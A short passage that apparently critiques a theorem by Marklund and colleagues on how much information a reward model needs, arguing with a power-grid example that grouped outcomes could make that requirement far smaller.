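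The best objection to the theorem is that its first condition rules out generalisation. If the true rewards of different outcomes were independent, a reward model could do no better than chance on responses it hadn't seen, yet reward models regularly do better. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same true reward. In this version, p depends on how easily the agent can reach a group, not on how easily it can reach a single outcome.

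They argue that this may not reduce the information needed, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. A power grid, for example, could run for a year without a blackout in countless ways. If the group of such outcomes contained just 1,000, each with an independent 1% chance of being attainable, there would be a 99.996% chance that the agent could reach at least one. If other groups were similar, 1/p would fall from 100 to about 1, and the theorem would no longer require an enormous amount of information.
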